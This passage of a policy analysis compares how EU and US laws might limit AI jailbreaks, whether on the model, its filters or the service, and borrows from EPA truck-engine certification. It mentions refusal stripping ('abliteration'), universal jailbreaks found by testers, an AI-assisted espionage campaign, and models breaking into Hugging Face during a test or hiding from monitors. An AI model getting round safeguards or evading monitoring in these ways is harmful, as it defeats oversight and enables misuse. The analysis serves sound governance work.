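The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 2,700 times as much. Abliteration presumably needs even less. Someone who strips the refusals from an open model and publishes the result would therefore not become its provider under the computing criterion. The AI Office might still argue that he had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. Even then, he might mainly have to document his changes, because the Commission limits modifiers' duties.

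The high threshold does protect small companies. The heat-pump seller in the earlier example could fine-tune a rented model on its customer emails without taking on a frontier developer's duties. The original developer remains largely responsible for easily removed refusals and has to plan for hostile fine-tuning when it decides how to release the model. This division seems fair, as long as the regulator can enforce the rules against the original developer.

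A foreign developer can avoid some of these duties by explicitly excluding use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells the product there, that company becomes the model's provider. A small deployer that chooses such a model could therefore take on duties it cannot realistically meet.

### What developers owe the companies that build on their models

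Article 25 deals with companies that change or combine parts of high-risk systems. If the heat-pump company started using its support chatbot to screen job applicants, it would turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become its provider. It would then have to comply with Article 15, even though it couldn't retrain the model.

Under the text that the European Union adopted in 2026, the company that first sold the chatbot system would have to help, including by providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and "failure modes", and targeted access for testing. A list of known jailbreaks could reasonably count as information about failure modes. But the seller does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough, and many sellers will probably include one.

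Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with suppliers of its models and tools, setting out the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even if those are open-source. It is hard to see how an open-weight developer could sign an agreement with every company that downloads its model.

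Even outside high-risk uses, developers of general-purpose models must give information to the companies that build on them. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that models under a qualifying free and open-source licence are exempt from the transparency duties unless they carry systemic risk, so the most capable open models are still covered. The exemption reduces the work for small open projects, but their users may get no documentation at all.

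A frontier developer's customers may not see its jailbreak results. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the developer publishes a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A deployer deciding whether to buy an extra filter would probably need more detail than a summary would provide.

A company that puts its own model into its own product has both sets of duties, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says that the AI Office then supervises both the model and the product, with some exceptions. The AI Office could therefore examine ChatGPT's model, filters and account records together. If another company builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot while the AI Office supervises the model. The two authorities would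 have to share test results to find out whether the model or the chatbot had failed.

### The 2026 changes and the ban on intimate imagery

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for many systems in listed fields such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product laws such as the rules on machinery. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the delay to important safeguards. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

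The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban may be the closest thing in European law to a jailbreak limit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament added the ban, which the Commission had not proposed.

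A system made for this purpose is banned outright. For an ordinary image generator, the wording depends on the system and its safeguards. Providers may not sell it if both of these conditions hold:

- forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent such images and correct misuse.

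A model that would readily produce forbidden images can therefore be legal inside a product whose filters reliably block them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. These should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, and providers should respond when someone succeeds. This is close to a limit on the whole service, but without a numerical threshold.

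The lack of a number leaves much to interpretation. Whether the outcome is "reproducible", for example, depends on how many times a tester tries. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent forbidden images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A court would still have to decide what counts as a sufficient reduction.

The ban is harder to apply to open models. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove a text model's safeguards in ten minutes. If someone can do the same to an image model, it is unclear whether that counts as a "significant technical modification", because changing the weights sounds significant but using the tool takes hardly any skill. It is also uncertain whether weights published without an interface count as a system, since the Act treats a model as a component. The recitals mention open-source releases,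 so lawmakers evidently meant the ban to cover some of them.

The ban also requires a system intended for intimate images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. This has to be done outside the model, because a model cannot check consent, as Narayanan and Kapoor's reader had pointed out.

Deployers have a much lighter duty. They break the ban only if they use a system to make forbidden images. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for ordinary work does not break it, even if the company that sold the generator should have added better filters.

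### Where a European number could come from

The Act leaves the technical details of Article 15 to standards. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these, including standards on robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. If the Commission accepts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the standards have been delayed, which made compliance harder than expected.

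A standard could therefore introduce a numeric limit without a change in the law. Like China's, it would be formally voluntary but hard to ignore. But it would apply to high-risk systems such as hiring tools, so it would do little about a general chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. Standard-setters would also have to choose a measure carefully. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and altered inputs, and that a system can look more robust under some accuracy measures than others. The resilience gap in the MLCommons benchmark has a similar weakness.

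Companies may also be able to avoid such a standard by getting a cybersecurity certificate under another EU law, which can count as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 as far as it covers the same requirements. If the certificate mainly concerned ordinary software flaws, a regulator would have to decide whether it covered jailbreaks.

The final Code of Practice, the obvious place for a numeric jailbreak limit on frontier models, does not contain one. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and stated that none should be expected in the final version.

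It does, however, say that appropriate safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art. This could work as a limit that rises as filters improve, without lawmakers having to keep updating a number. The AI Office could argue, for example, that Grok 4.5's safeguards were not state of the art, because FAR.AI broke them so cheaply while two competing products withstood its attacks. But a developer couldn't know in advance exactly what it had to achieve, and it could reasonably object if the leading product had reached its score by refusing many more harmless requests.

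## American frontier AI laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and members of Congress introduced two federal bills in July 2026. None of them appears to set a maximum jailbreak rate or a minimum number of hours that finding a jailbreak must take. But they show that a law can use one criterion to decide which companies it covers and another to decide what those companies must do.

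A law's trigger is the fact that brings someone under it, and the object of its duty is what that person has to build, test or control. If a town requires anyone who owns a dog over 40 kilograms to fence their garden, owning the dog is the trigger and the fence is the object. Likewise, a jailbreak law could use the model to determine which companies it covers but apply its limit to the deployed service.

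### The state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

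To count as a frontier developer, someone must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing themselves. The law therefore seems not to cover someone who fine-tunes another company's model for a few hours or strips out its refusals with Heretic.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they apply mitigations and use third parties to check that they work. The law doesn't specify whether the mitigations must be in the model or in the system around it, so refusal training, classifiers and account bans could all count. It defines deploying a model as making it available "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers a chatbot, an API and a downloadable model.

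The company also has to comply with its own framework. If it promised that an expert would need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak for its filtered product, California could hold it to that figure. But the law doesn't require it to promise a number, and a vague promise is easier to keep. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's requirements as disclosure and transparency obligations, which seems right. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which gives published test results some legal force. A company that presented a score with filters as the score of the model alone might break that rule.

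SB 53 does not require developers to report a successful jailbreak in itself. They have to report harm from misuse only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would presumably not have qualified.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in 2026 and now largely follows California's approach. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 as "closely related" laws. All three focus on the companies that train frontier models, so the heat-pump company with its rented chatbot would have no duties under SB 53. Colorado's AI Act also covers the downstream deployment of high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role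 as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest American attempt to regulate the whole service. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*.

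The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. A company is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it;
- it offers the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism";
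- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year.

The trigger depends on computing power, revenue and how the company offers the system. SB 53 has no equivalent hosting condition.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from answering, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that it or the Homeland Security secretary had identified as a risk. Breaking the law or the terms of service would be grounds for suspension, so GTG-1002's accounts would have qualified. "Use pattern" also seems broad enough to cover an attack that hackers spread over many accounts.

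All of these controls are separate from the model's refusal training, so Anthropic could not comply by training Claude to refuse more requests. Even a company whose model nobody could jailbreak would need a way to cut off users. But the bill does not require companies to be good at detecting the misusers they must be able to suspend. A company that took two months to detect a hacking campaign would comply with this requirement as long as it could then ban the accounts. The bill sets no limit on jailbreaks, detection times or mistaken bans.

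The AI Kill Switch Act would place the duty on the company that runs the service, an approach that fits cloud platforms. For example, it would cover Microsoft directly if Microsoft earns enough from the OpenAI models it hosts.

The heat-pump company earns far too little to be covered, but it might still have to change its chatbot. OpenAI might make its optional user identifier compulsory so that it can suspend individual visitors to the chatbot. TechRepublic points out that a federal order could also limit businesses' access to the hosted models they depend on. The government could ask providers to prepare for this by moving customers to an earlier version, much as Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

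The emergency powers are poorly suited to ordinary jailbreaks. Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident", and most of the listed incidents involve an AI acting against its developer's intentions, such as by hiding from a monitoring system. A jailbreak might qualify if it led to conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have triggered these powers, because it happened during a test, as Anadolu Agency notes.

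The bill would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights, since such a developer hosts nothing. When updating the definitions, the Homeland Security secretary must consider how companies release their weights. But no definition can let a developer suspend someone running a private copy.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day. The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model and sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the past three years.

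| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | hire a licensed body to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

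That body, an "independent verification organization", has to judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Filters and account monitoring can count toward that level, because the assessment covers the company's governance, risk monitoring and mitigation as a whole. But the definition would let a very useful model pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful one would need.

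Assessors could still introduce a numerical limit through their methods. To get a licence, an assessor has to tell the Commerce Department which benchmarks and metrics it will use. One might propose a 5% cap on the filtered product's attack success rate, and another a minimum cost for a successful jailbreak, based on FAR.AI's method. Developers would then have a reason to hire the more lenient assessor. The department could prevent this by using its power to set minimum requirements for assessments. It would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if the assessor's methods became obsolete.

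Licensed assessors would also get much better access than outside testers have now. The FRONTIER Act would give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems, which should be enough to test the model with its filters off and check how quickly the company bans misusers. An assessor who concludes that new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding would have to report this within seven days. A new universal jailbreak might well invalidate such a finding. Deployers would see less than assessors, because the public report may omit details of the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms".

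The bill refers mainly to models, but it also covers how companies offer them. It defines a "substantial modification" of a model as a significant change in how the company deploys it, such as adding a feature, allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that warrants a new risk assessment. A developer could therefore have to publish a new report even if it hasn't retrained the model.

The bill's emergency orders are triggered by a model's risk but can restrict the service. The Commerce secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply only to certain people or "channels of access", and could depend on whether "specified safeguards" were in place. In the dispute over Fable 5, such an order could have suspended public access until Anthropic repaired the filter, without restricting Mythos 5's partners. But the government would have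 needed to find a risk of harm on the scale in SB 53, and Amazon's report would hardly have been enough.

An order would also have to state its basis and how to get it lifted. The bill would require notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Commerce would have to use this procedure for any restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk, though it might still try to justify an export-control order on other grounds. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress should act because the government can now restrict frontier models under older, legally questionable powers without giving the company due process.

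The scales for grading jailbreaks treat help from other companies' models as already available. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address this weakness by excluding information from catastrophic risk only if it is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to a badly protected competitor. But the FRONTIER Act also counts weapons help only if it is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a free open-weight model is publicly available, so it is unclear how much protection the foundation-model wording would give.

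The bill would also stop states from adding transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting duties for developers, but states could still regulate how deployers use AI systems. A state that wanted a jailbreak limit would have a much safer legal basis for applying it to deployers such as the heat-pump company, which can do little about a jailbreak of the model it rents.

### Measured capability as a trigger

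President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead "covers" a model based on its measured cyber capability. The order leaves deployment safeguards to voluntary cooperation between the developer and the government. Ten days later, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it was evidently willing to go beyond voluntary cooperation.

A legal trigger based on a model's capabilities fits the danger better than one based on training compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may include a large model that is poor at hacking and miss a smaller one that is very good at it. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when it can't yet measure the model's hacking skill. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the law's definitions, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will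 apply and whether outsiders can check this.

The capability test should use the model without filters and, as far as possible, without refusals. Otherwise, a developer could avoid coverage by making the model refuse the test questions. Once the model is covered, a jailbreak limit can apply to the product with its filters or to the whole service.

For example, a regulator could measure the hacking skill of the model inside Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once, then test the two products separately. Fable 5 might have to meet a 5% cap on hacking help for the public. For Mythos 5, the regulator could check how Anthropic vets its partners and test only the requests still forbidden to them. Anthropic couldn't avoid the rules by renaming the model, and its filters would still count in its favor.

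This design seems better than using the model for both the trigger and the object, at least for closed products. It doesn't work as well for open-weight models, which may have no service to test, so the law would need a separate rule for releasing their weights.

| | Trigger | Object of the duty | Do safeguards outside the model count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | training compute; company revenue for most duties | the developer's risk framework and public statements | yes, if they are part of the framework | in force |
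| AI Kill Switch Act | computing cost, revenue from the system and hosted access | control over the running service | yes, the duty is to have some of them | bill |
| FRONTIER Act | training compute; revenue and AI spending for higher tiers | the developer's risk management; emergency orders can restrict access | yes | bill |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | measured cyber capability | cooperation on deployment safeguards | yes, through voluntary cooperation | executive order |

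### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, that regulation should put less weight on individual models. They would choose which companies to cover based on features such as spending on AI research and development, and have the rules address each company's conduct as a whole.

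One of their reasons is that compute thresholds become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, and a model can improve by doing more computing when it answers. Another is that some risks arise before a company releases anything, such as when it uses a powerful model internally or fails to protect the weights from theft. A spending threshold also exempts small companies.

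The FRONTIER Act moves partly in this direction. An earlier draft, from June 2026, defined large developers by annual revenue of at least $500 million (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The July bill lowered the revenue requirement and added the spending tests, which should cover companies that spend heavily on AI but don't yet sell much. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion and had no revenue would still be in the lowest tier.

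For jailbreaks, the best argument for inspecting the company is that a good score today is weak evidence of what will happen after someone finds a new attack. An inspector could check how quickly the company repairs jailbreaks, whether it tests each release and whether enough people investigate suspicious accounts. The administration's complaint that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's report was also about the company's conduct.

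But a company can have good procedures and a badly protected product. Google and xAI are large enough to be covered by any sensible company-based rule, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in their products. An inspector who read only the companies' policies might have missed these. Company size may therefore be a useful way to decide who a jailbreak law covers, but what the law requires them to protect should still include something that a tester can attack.

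Size thresholds can also exclude dangerous developers. The findings in SB 53 acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and might then need further legislation. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a dangerous model became much cheaper to train, Congress would probably have to change the law to cover its developer.

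### After the midterm elections

Neither federal bill had become law by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought his AI proposals could be ready for a floor vote in December. The AI Kill Switch Act apparently remains in committee too.

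Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. California could then keep a tougher rule for developers, so a state that wanted a jailbreak limit would have less reason to aim it at deployers.

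The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised the July bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but a new version would normally need Trump's signature. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would reduce their committees' authority. States may move faster, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

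## Truck engines and whole trucks: an older choice between component and product

American law sets no numeric limit on jailbreaks, but it has long limited pollution from truck engines, which, like AI models, are components that one company builds and many others install. Cummins, for example, builds diesel engines and sells them to truck makers. A truck's pollution depends on its engine, but also on its weight, shape and gearing, which Cummins doesn't control. Regulators therefore had to decide whether to limit the engine, the truck or both. The comparison with AI is only an analogy, and some of the parallels below fail.

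### Why the engine has its own limit

Before a company can sell a new car or a new truck engine in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the design meets its pollution limits. EPA certifies passenger cars as whole vehicles, but for heavy trucks, its limits on smog-forming gases and soot mostly apply to the engine.

The likely reason is that a carmaker usually designs the engine and body together and sells many copies of the same combination, while one heavy-duty engine model may end up in a long-distance tractor, a bus or a concrete mixer, each from a different manufacturer. Testing every combination would be expensive, but one laboratory test of the engine can serve for all of them.

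That test measures pollution per unit of work the engine does. On the road,

emissions per mile = emissions per unit of engine work × engine work per mile

The engine maker controls the first factor. The truck maker has more influence over the second, because a heavy or badly shaped truck needs more work to move.

A law can also limit one kind of pollution from the engine and another from the whole product. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs* notes that some equipment has an engine-based limit for exhaust and an equipment-based limit for evaporating fuel. A jailbreak law could likewise decide separately for nerve-agent instructions and hacking campaigns whether the limit applies to the model or the deployed system.

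### Two limits on one truck

Regulating greenhouse gases made the choice harder, because a truck maker can save a lot of fuel without changing the engine. In 2011 EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the first greenhouse-gas and fuel-efficiency rules for heavy trucks. The agencies tightened the rules in 2016, with the last stage due in 2027.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *Appendix to Emergency Motion of July 17, 2018* reproduces parts of the 2016 rule, which set limits for tractors, trailers, heavy pickups and vans, and "vocational" vehicles such as buses. The rule also set separate limits for the engines in tractors and vocational vehicles, so a tractor had to meet one limit and its engine another. The Congressional Research Service's *Phase 2 Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Fuel Efficiency Standards for Heavy-Duty Vehicles* says that this structure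 came from the 2011 rule.

Daimler, Navistar, Paccar and Volvo, the four big North American truck makers, wanted a single limit on the complete vehicle. At a 2015 hearing, according to Trailer/Body Builders, they said that an engine's efficiency depends on the truck around it, and that equipment to improve the engine adds weight and needs space and cooling, which can worsen the truck's aerodynamics. They also pointed to a trade-off between engine efficiency and emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. They warned that expensive engine technology might save little fuel on real routes and lead customers to keep older, dirtier trucks for longer.

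*Truck Makers Seek Complete-Vehicle GHG Rule* (Cullen, 2015) quotes Volvo's chief executive, Olof Persson, as saying that there were "no loose engines pulling freight down American highways". He thought a strict engine limit could make the whole truck less efficient. As an invented example, suppose a new engine emits 5% less per unit of work, but its larger cooling system makes the truck need 7% more work per mile. The truck then emits about 2% more per mile (0.95 × 1.07 ≈ 1.02). The same thing could happen under a limit on the AI model alone, if training the model to refuse more made the product worse for honest users than an outside filter would.

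The agencies kept the engine limit because they wanted manufacturers to use the available engine improvements. With a limit on the truck alone, a manufacturer might pass by fitting better tyres and aerodynamic panels without improving the engine. In their proposal, they called a separate engine standard "fundamental to the success of the program", and Cummins quoted the phrase with approval at the hearing. Cummins added that the engine standard was clearly defined, made companies control carbon dioxide and other pollutants together, and was the only standard that measured the engine under changing speeds and loads. A consultant to the Environmental Defense Fund argued that engine standards gave "measurable and durable" reductions, according to Transport Topics' *GHG Comments Reveal Rift Among Industry Stakeholders*.

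Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. A whole-truck limit gives a company that builds whole trucks more freedom, because it can choose the cheapest place to save fuel. Cummins, which sells engines, benefits from a test that its product can pass on its own. AI companies might divide similarly, with those that run their own apps preferring a limit on the product.

Cummins also said that 40% of the fuel savings in an experimental truck it had built with Peterbilt came from the engine. It cited this figure to show that engine makers could meet the new limits. But the figure implies that 60% of the savings came from elsewhere, and a limit on the engine alone would not have encouraged those.

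### What a double limit costs

Cummins complained that the proposed truck limits seemed to depend on engine improvements beyond those in the engine limits. A truck maker might then need a better engine than the law required anyone to sell. A jailbreak law with separate limits for models and products could put a deployer in the same position if its model barely met the model limit and no affordable filter could make the product meet the product limit.

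The agencies estimated a truck's emissions with a computer simulation that needed engine data. Cummins objected that this would make its confidential business information public. Volvo thought some of the simulation's assumptions were wrong.

Physical tests were expensive too. Park (2015), in *GHG Phase 2 Rules Don't Pass OEM Muster... Yet*, reports that one manufacturer expected to spend $8.5 million on about 130 tests, or about $65,000 per test, to show how well its engine and transmission worked together. The company would have had to test again for each new calibration. Another manufacturer worried that certification would leave its powertrains "frozen", although truck owners routinely have an engine's power changed when their work changes. Deployers who rewrite their system prompts would have the same complaint.

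Limits on new engines also left a gap for old engines in new trucks. A glider kit is a new truck without an engine, to be fitted with a used or rebuilt one. Volvo's lawyer warned that glider kits could become a loophole for selling otherwise new trucks that didn't meet current limits. The 2016 rule required the old engine to meet the limits for the year the truck was assembled, with some exceptions for small businesses. In July 2018 EPA gave small glider makers a conditional assurance that it would not enforce the rule against them, and three environmental groups went to court.

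A jailbreak limit that covered only new models would leave a similar gap, because a company could build a new product on an old model with weak safeguards.

### What remains of the rules

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) later repealed the greenhouse-gas standards for all vehicles and engines, with effect from 20 April 2026. EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act did not authorise it to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. This reasoning applies equally to engines and trucks, so the repeal is little evidence about which is better to regulate.

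NHTSA's fuel-efficiency standards rest on a different law, and EPA's repeal doesn't cover them. When NHTSA issued the 2016 rule, it wrote that the standards would stay at their final level until a later rulemaking changed them. It was still making technical corrections to its engine and vehicle rules in March 2024 (NHTSA, 2024).

The older engine limits, on smog and soot, may also change. In December 2022, EPA adopted stricter limits for engines starting with model year 2027. In July 2026 it proposed to amend them and to introduce nonconformance penalties, which let a manufacturer pay to sell engines that exceed a limit. The California Attorney General (2026) and other states and cities oppose the proposal, saying it would increase pollution.

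NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy-Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026) objects in particular to ending "derates". Many diesel trucks spray a fluid into the exhaust to break down NOx. If the fluid runs out, a derate reduces the engine's power until the driver refills the tank, so drivers can't save money by running without the fluid.

### Shipping an engine without its exhaust treatment

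The equipment that cleans a diesel truck's exhaust sits outside the engine, in a position that depends on the truck. An engine maker may therefore need to certify an engine together with equipment that another company will install. The American legal term for this is "delegated assembly". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Delegated-assembly exemption* has applied to heavy-duty highway engines since model year 2010.

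The main rule is section 1068.261 of the general provisions in the Code of Federal Regulations. It works as follows:

1. The engine maker gets a certificate for the engine together with its exhaust treatment, and tells EPA how it will make sure that truck makers install the right parts.
2. It sends the truck maker detailed installation instructions and signs a contract that obliges the truck maker to follow them.
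3. It labels the engine to show that another company must complete it.
4. Each year the truck maker signs an affidavit that lists the part numbers it installed and confirms that it received enough parts for its engines.
5. If the engine maker learns that a truck maker has failed to do this, it must notify EPA within 15 days and send a full report within another 75.

The rule is stricter if the price of the engine doesn't include the exhaust treatment, presumably because the truck maker could then save money by leaving it out. Within 30 days of the first shipment, the engine maker must get written confirmation that the truck maker has ordered the parts, or stop shipping it that type of engine. The engine maker must also arrange audits of its customers. If it has 16 or more, four are audited each year, one from each quarter of a list ranked by how many engines they buy. If it has fewer, each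 is audited about once every four years. The auditors inspect some finished engines and check that the number of exhaust devices matches the number of engines.

The engine maker remains liable for how the engines perform in use. The truck maker is also responsible, because anyone who sells one of these engines without following the instructions breaks the law. EPA can stop the arrangement for one truck maker or for a whole family of engines.

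Delegated assembly isn't available for petrol boat engines, whose makers must install the exhaust treatment themselves or ship it with the engine, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Do delegated-assembly provisions apply for marine engines?* Another company can take over the certificate for a partly built engine, but normally only if it has "substantial control" over the design and assembly of the emission controls.

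### A model certified with its filters

A developer's model might meet a 5% cap only with a classifier attached, and a hosting company might license the model and run both on its own servers. A rule like the one for trucks could hold the developer responsible for the model and classifier together meeting the cap, without making the host repeat every test.

| Delegated assembly | A possible AI equivalent |
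|---|---|
| certificate for the engine with its exhaust treatment | certificate for the model with a specified classifier |
| installation instructions | required settings and thresholds |
| contract with the truck maker | contract that obliges the host to run the classifier |
| count of exhaust devices and engines | count of classifier checks and model answers |
| audits of some truck makers | unannounced tests through some hosts |
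| notice of failures within 15 days | notice of failures, probably within hours or days |

The count would be an easy and useful check. If a host's model gave a million answers in a month and its classifier checked only 940,000, 60,000 answers went out unchecked. A host could falsify its logs, just as a truck maker could lie in an affidavit.

Audits would still be needed even if the price included the classifier. When EPA decides whether to extend these duties to other parts, it considers whether a truck maker might ignore the instructions because a part is expensive or seems to hurt performance. A host may want to loosen even a free classifier if it annoys customers by blocking harmless requests.

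A small deployer would have little to do under this arrangement. The heat-pump company in the earlier example rents a model whose provider already runs the filters, so the company gets something like a finished engine. But a developer that remains liable might refuse to license its model to small hosts, because each one would need a contract and perhaps an audit.

The vehicle rules also let manufacturers authorise limited changes before a truck reaches its buyer. *Delegated assembly*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations still in place in August 2026, lets a dealer switch a truck from one certified set-up to another, for instance by changing the axle ratio. An AI developer could similarly certify several filter settings and let deployers choose among them.

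A company that modifies a certified engine may need its own certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What special provisions apply for equipment manufacturers modifying certified nonhandheld engines?* covers small engines such as those in lawn mowers. An equipment maker that fits an exhaust system outside the certified design becomes the engine's manufacturer and must certify it. A change outside the certified design seems a better trigger for jailbreak rules than the EU's computing threshold.

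A hosted model could also have an equivalent of a derate, in which it stops answering when its classifier doesn't respond. This would prevent accidental failures, but a host with full control of the software could remove the check. Delegated assembly also wouldn't suit most open-weight releases, which come without contracts or audits.

### Where the comparison fails

Engines don't face attackers who try thousands of fuels until one makes the engine pollute more. Some truck owners do disable their exhaust equipment, which the trade calls a "diesel delete". In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute them criminally, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, the magazine that published Park. A delete is more like removing the refusals from an open-weight model than like a jailbreak. It affects one truck, whereas a published universal jailbreak may let thousands of people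 misuse the same product that day.

Pollution also adds up across all trucks, so the 2016 rule let manufacturers average their results and trade credits. A company could make up for a dirtier engine by selling a cleaner one. Such averaging would make no sense for jailbreaks, because an attacker can choose the weakest product.

An exhaust catalyst keeps its part number for years, but a developer may change a classifier every week, so yearly affidavits would be far too slow for AI. The truck rules partly allow for changing parts. Engine makers must generally identify turbochargers by part number, but can describe air filters by performance. An AI certificate could describe a classifier by performance too, though a classifier that did well against last month's attacks might do worse against this month's.

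A laboratory can also weigh soot and measure NOx directly, while a jailbreak test depends on a fallible judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Someone still has to decide how to run the engine, and the 2022 rule covers a wider range of operating conditions than the earlier limits did. But a second laboratory that runs the same engine in the same way should get nearly the same result.

Emission test results are safe to publish, and EPA's rules don't let manufacturers keep them confidential once the engine is on sale. A regulator could publish a jailbreak success rate, but publishing the successful prompts would help attackers.

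The simulation that EPA used for whole trucks would be the hardest part to copy. It works because a truck's weight and air resistance can be measured separately and then combined with data about the engine. One can write a similar formula for AI:

product's failure rate = model's failure rate × share of those failures that the filters miss

In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded when filters were added, which implies that the filters missed about 5.1% of the model's failures. Attackers can raise that share by designing attacks to beat the model and filters together, whereas a truck's air resistance doesn't rise because someone wants the truck to fail.
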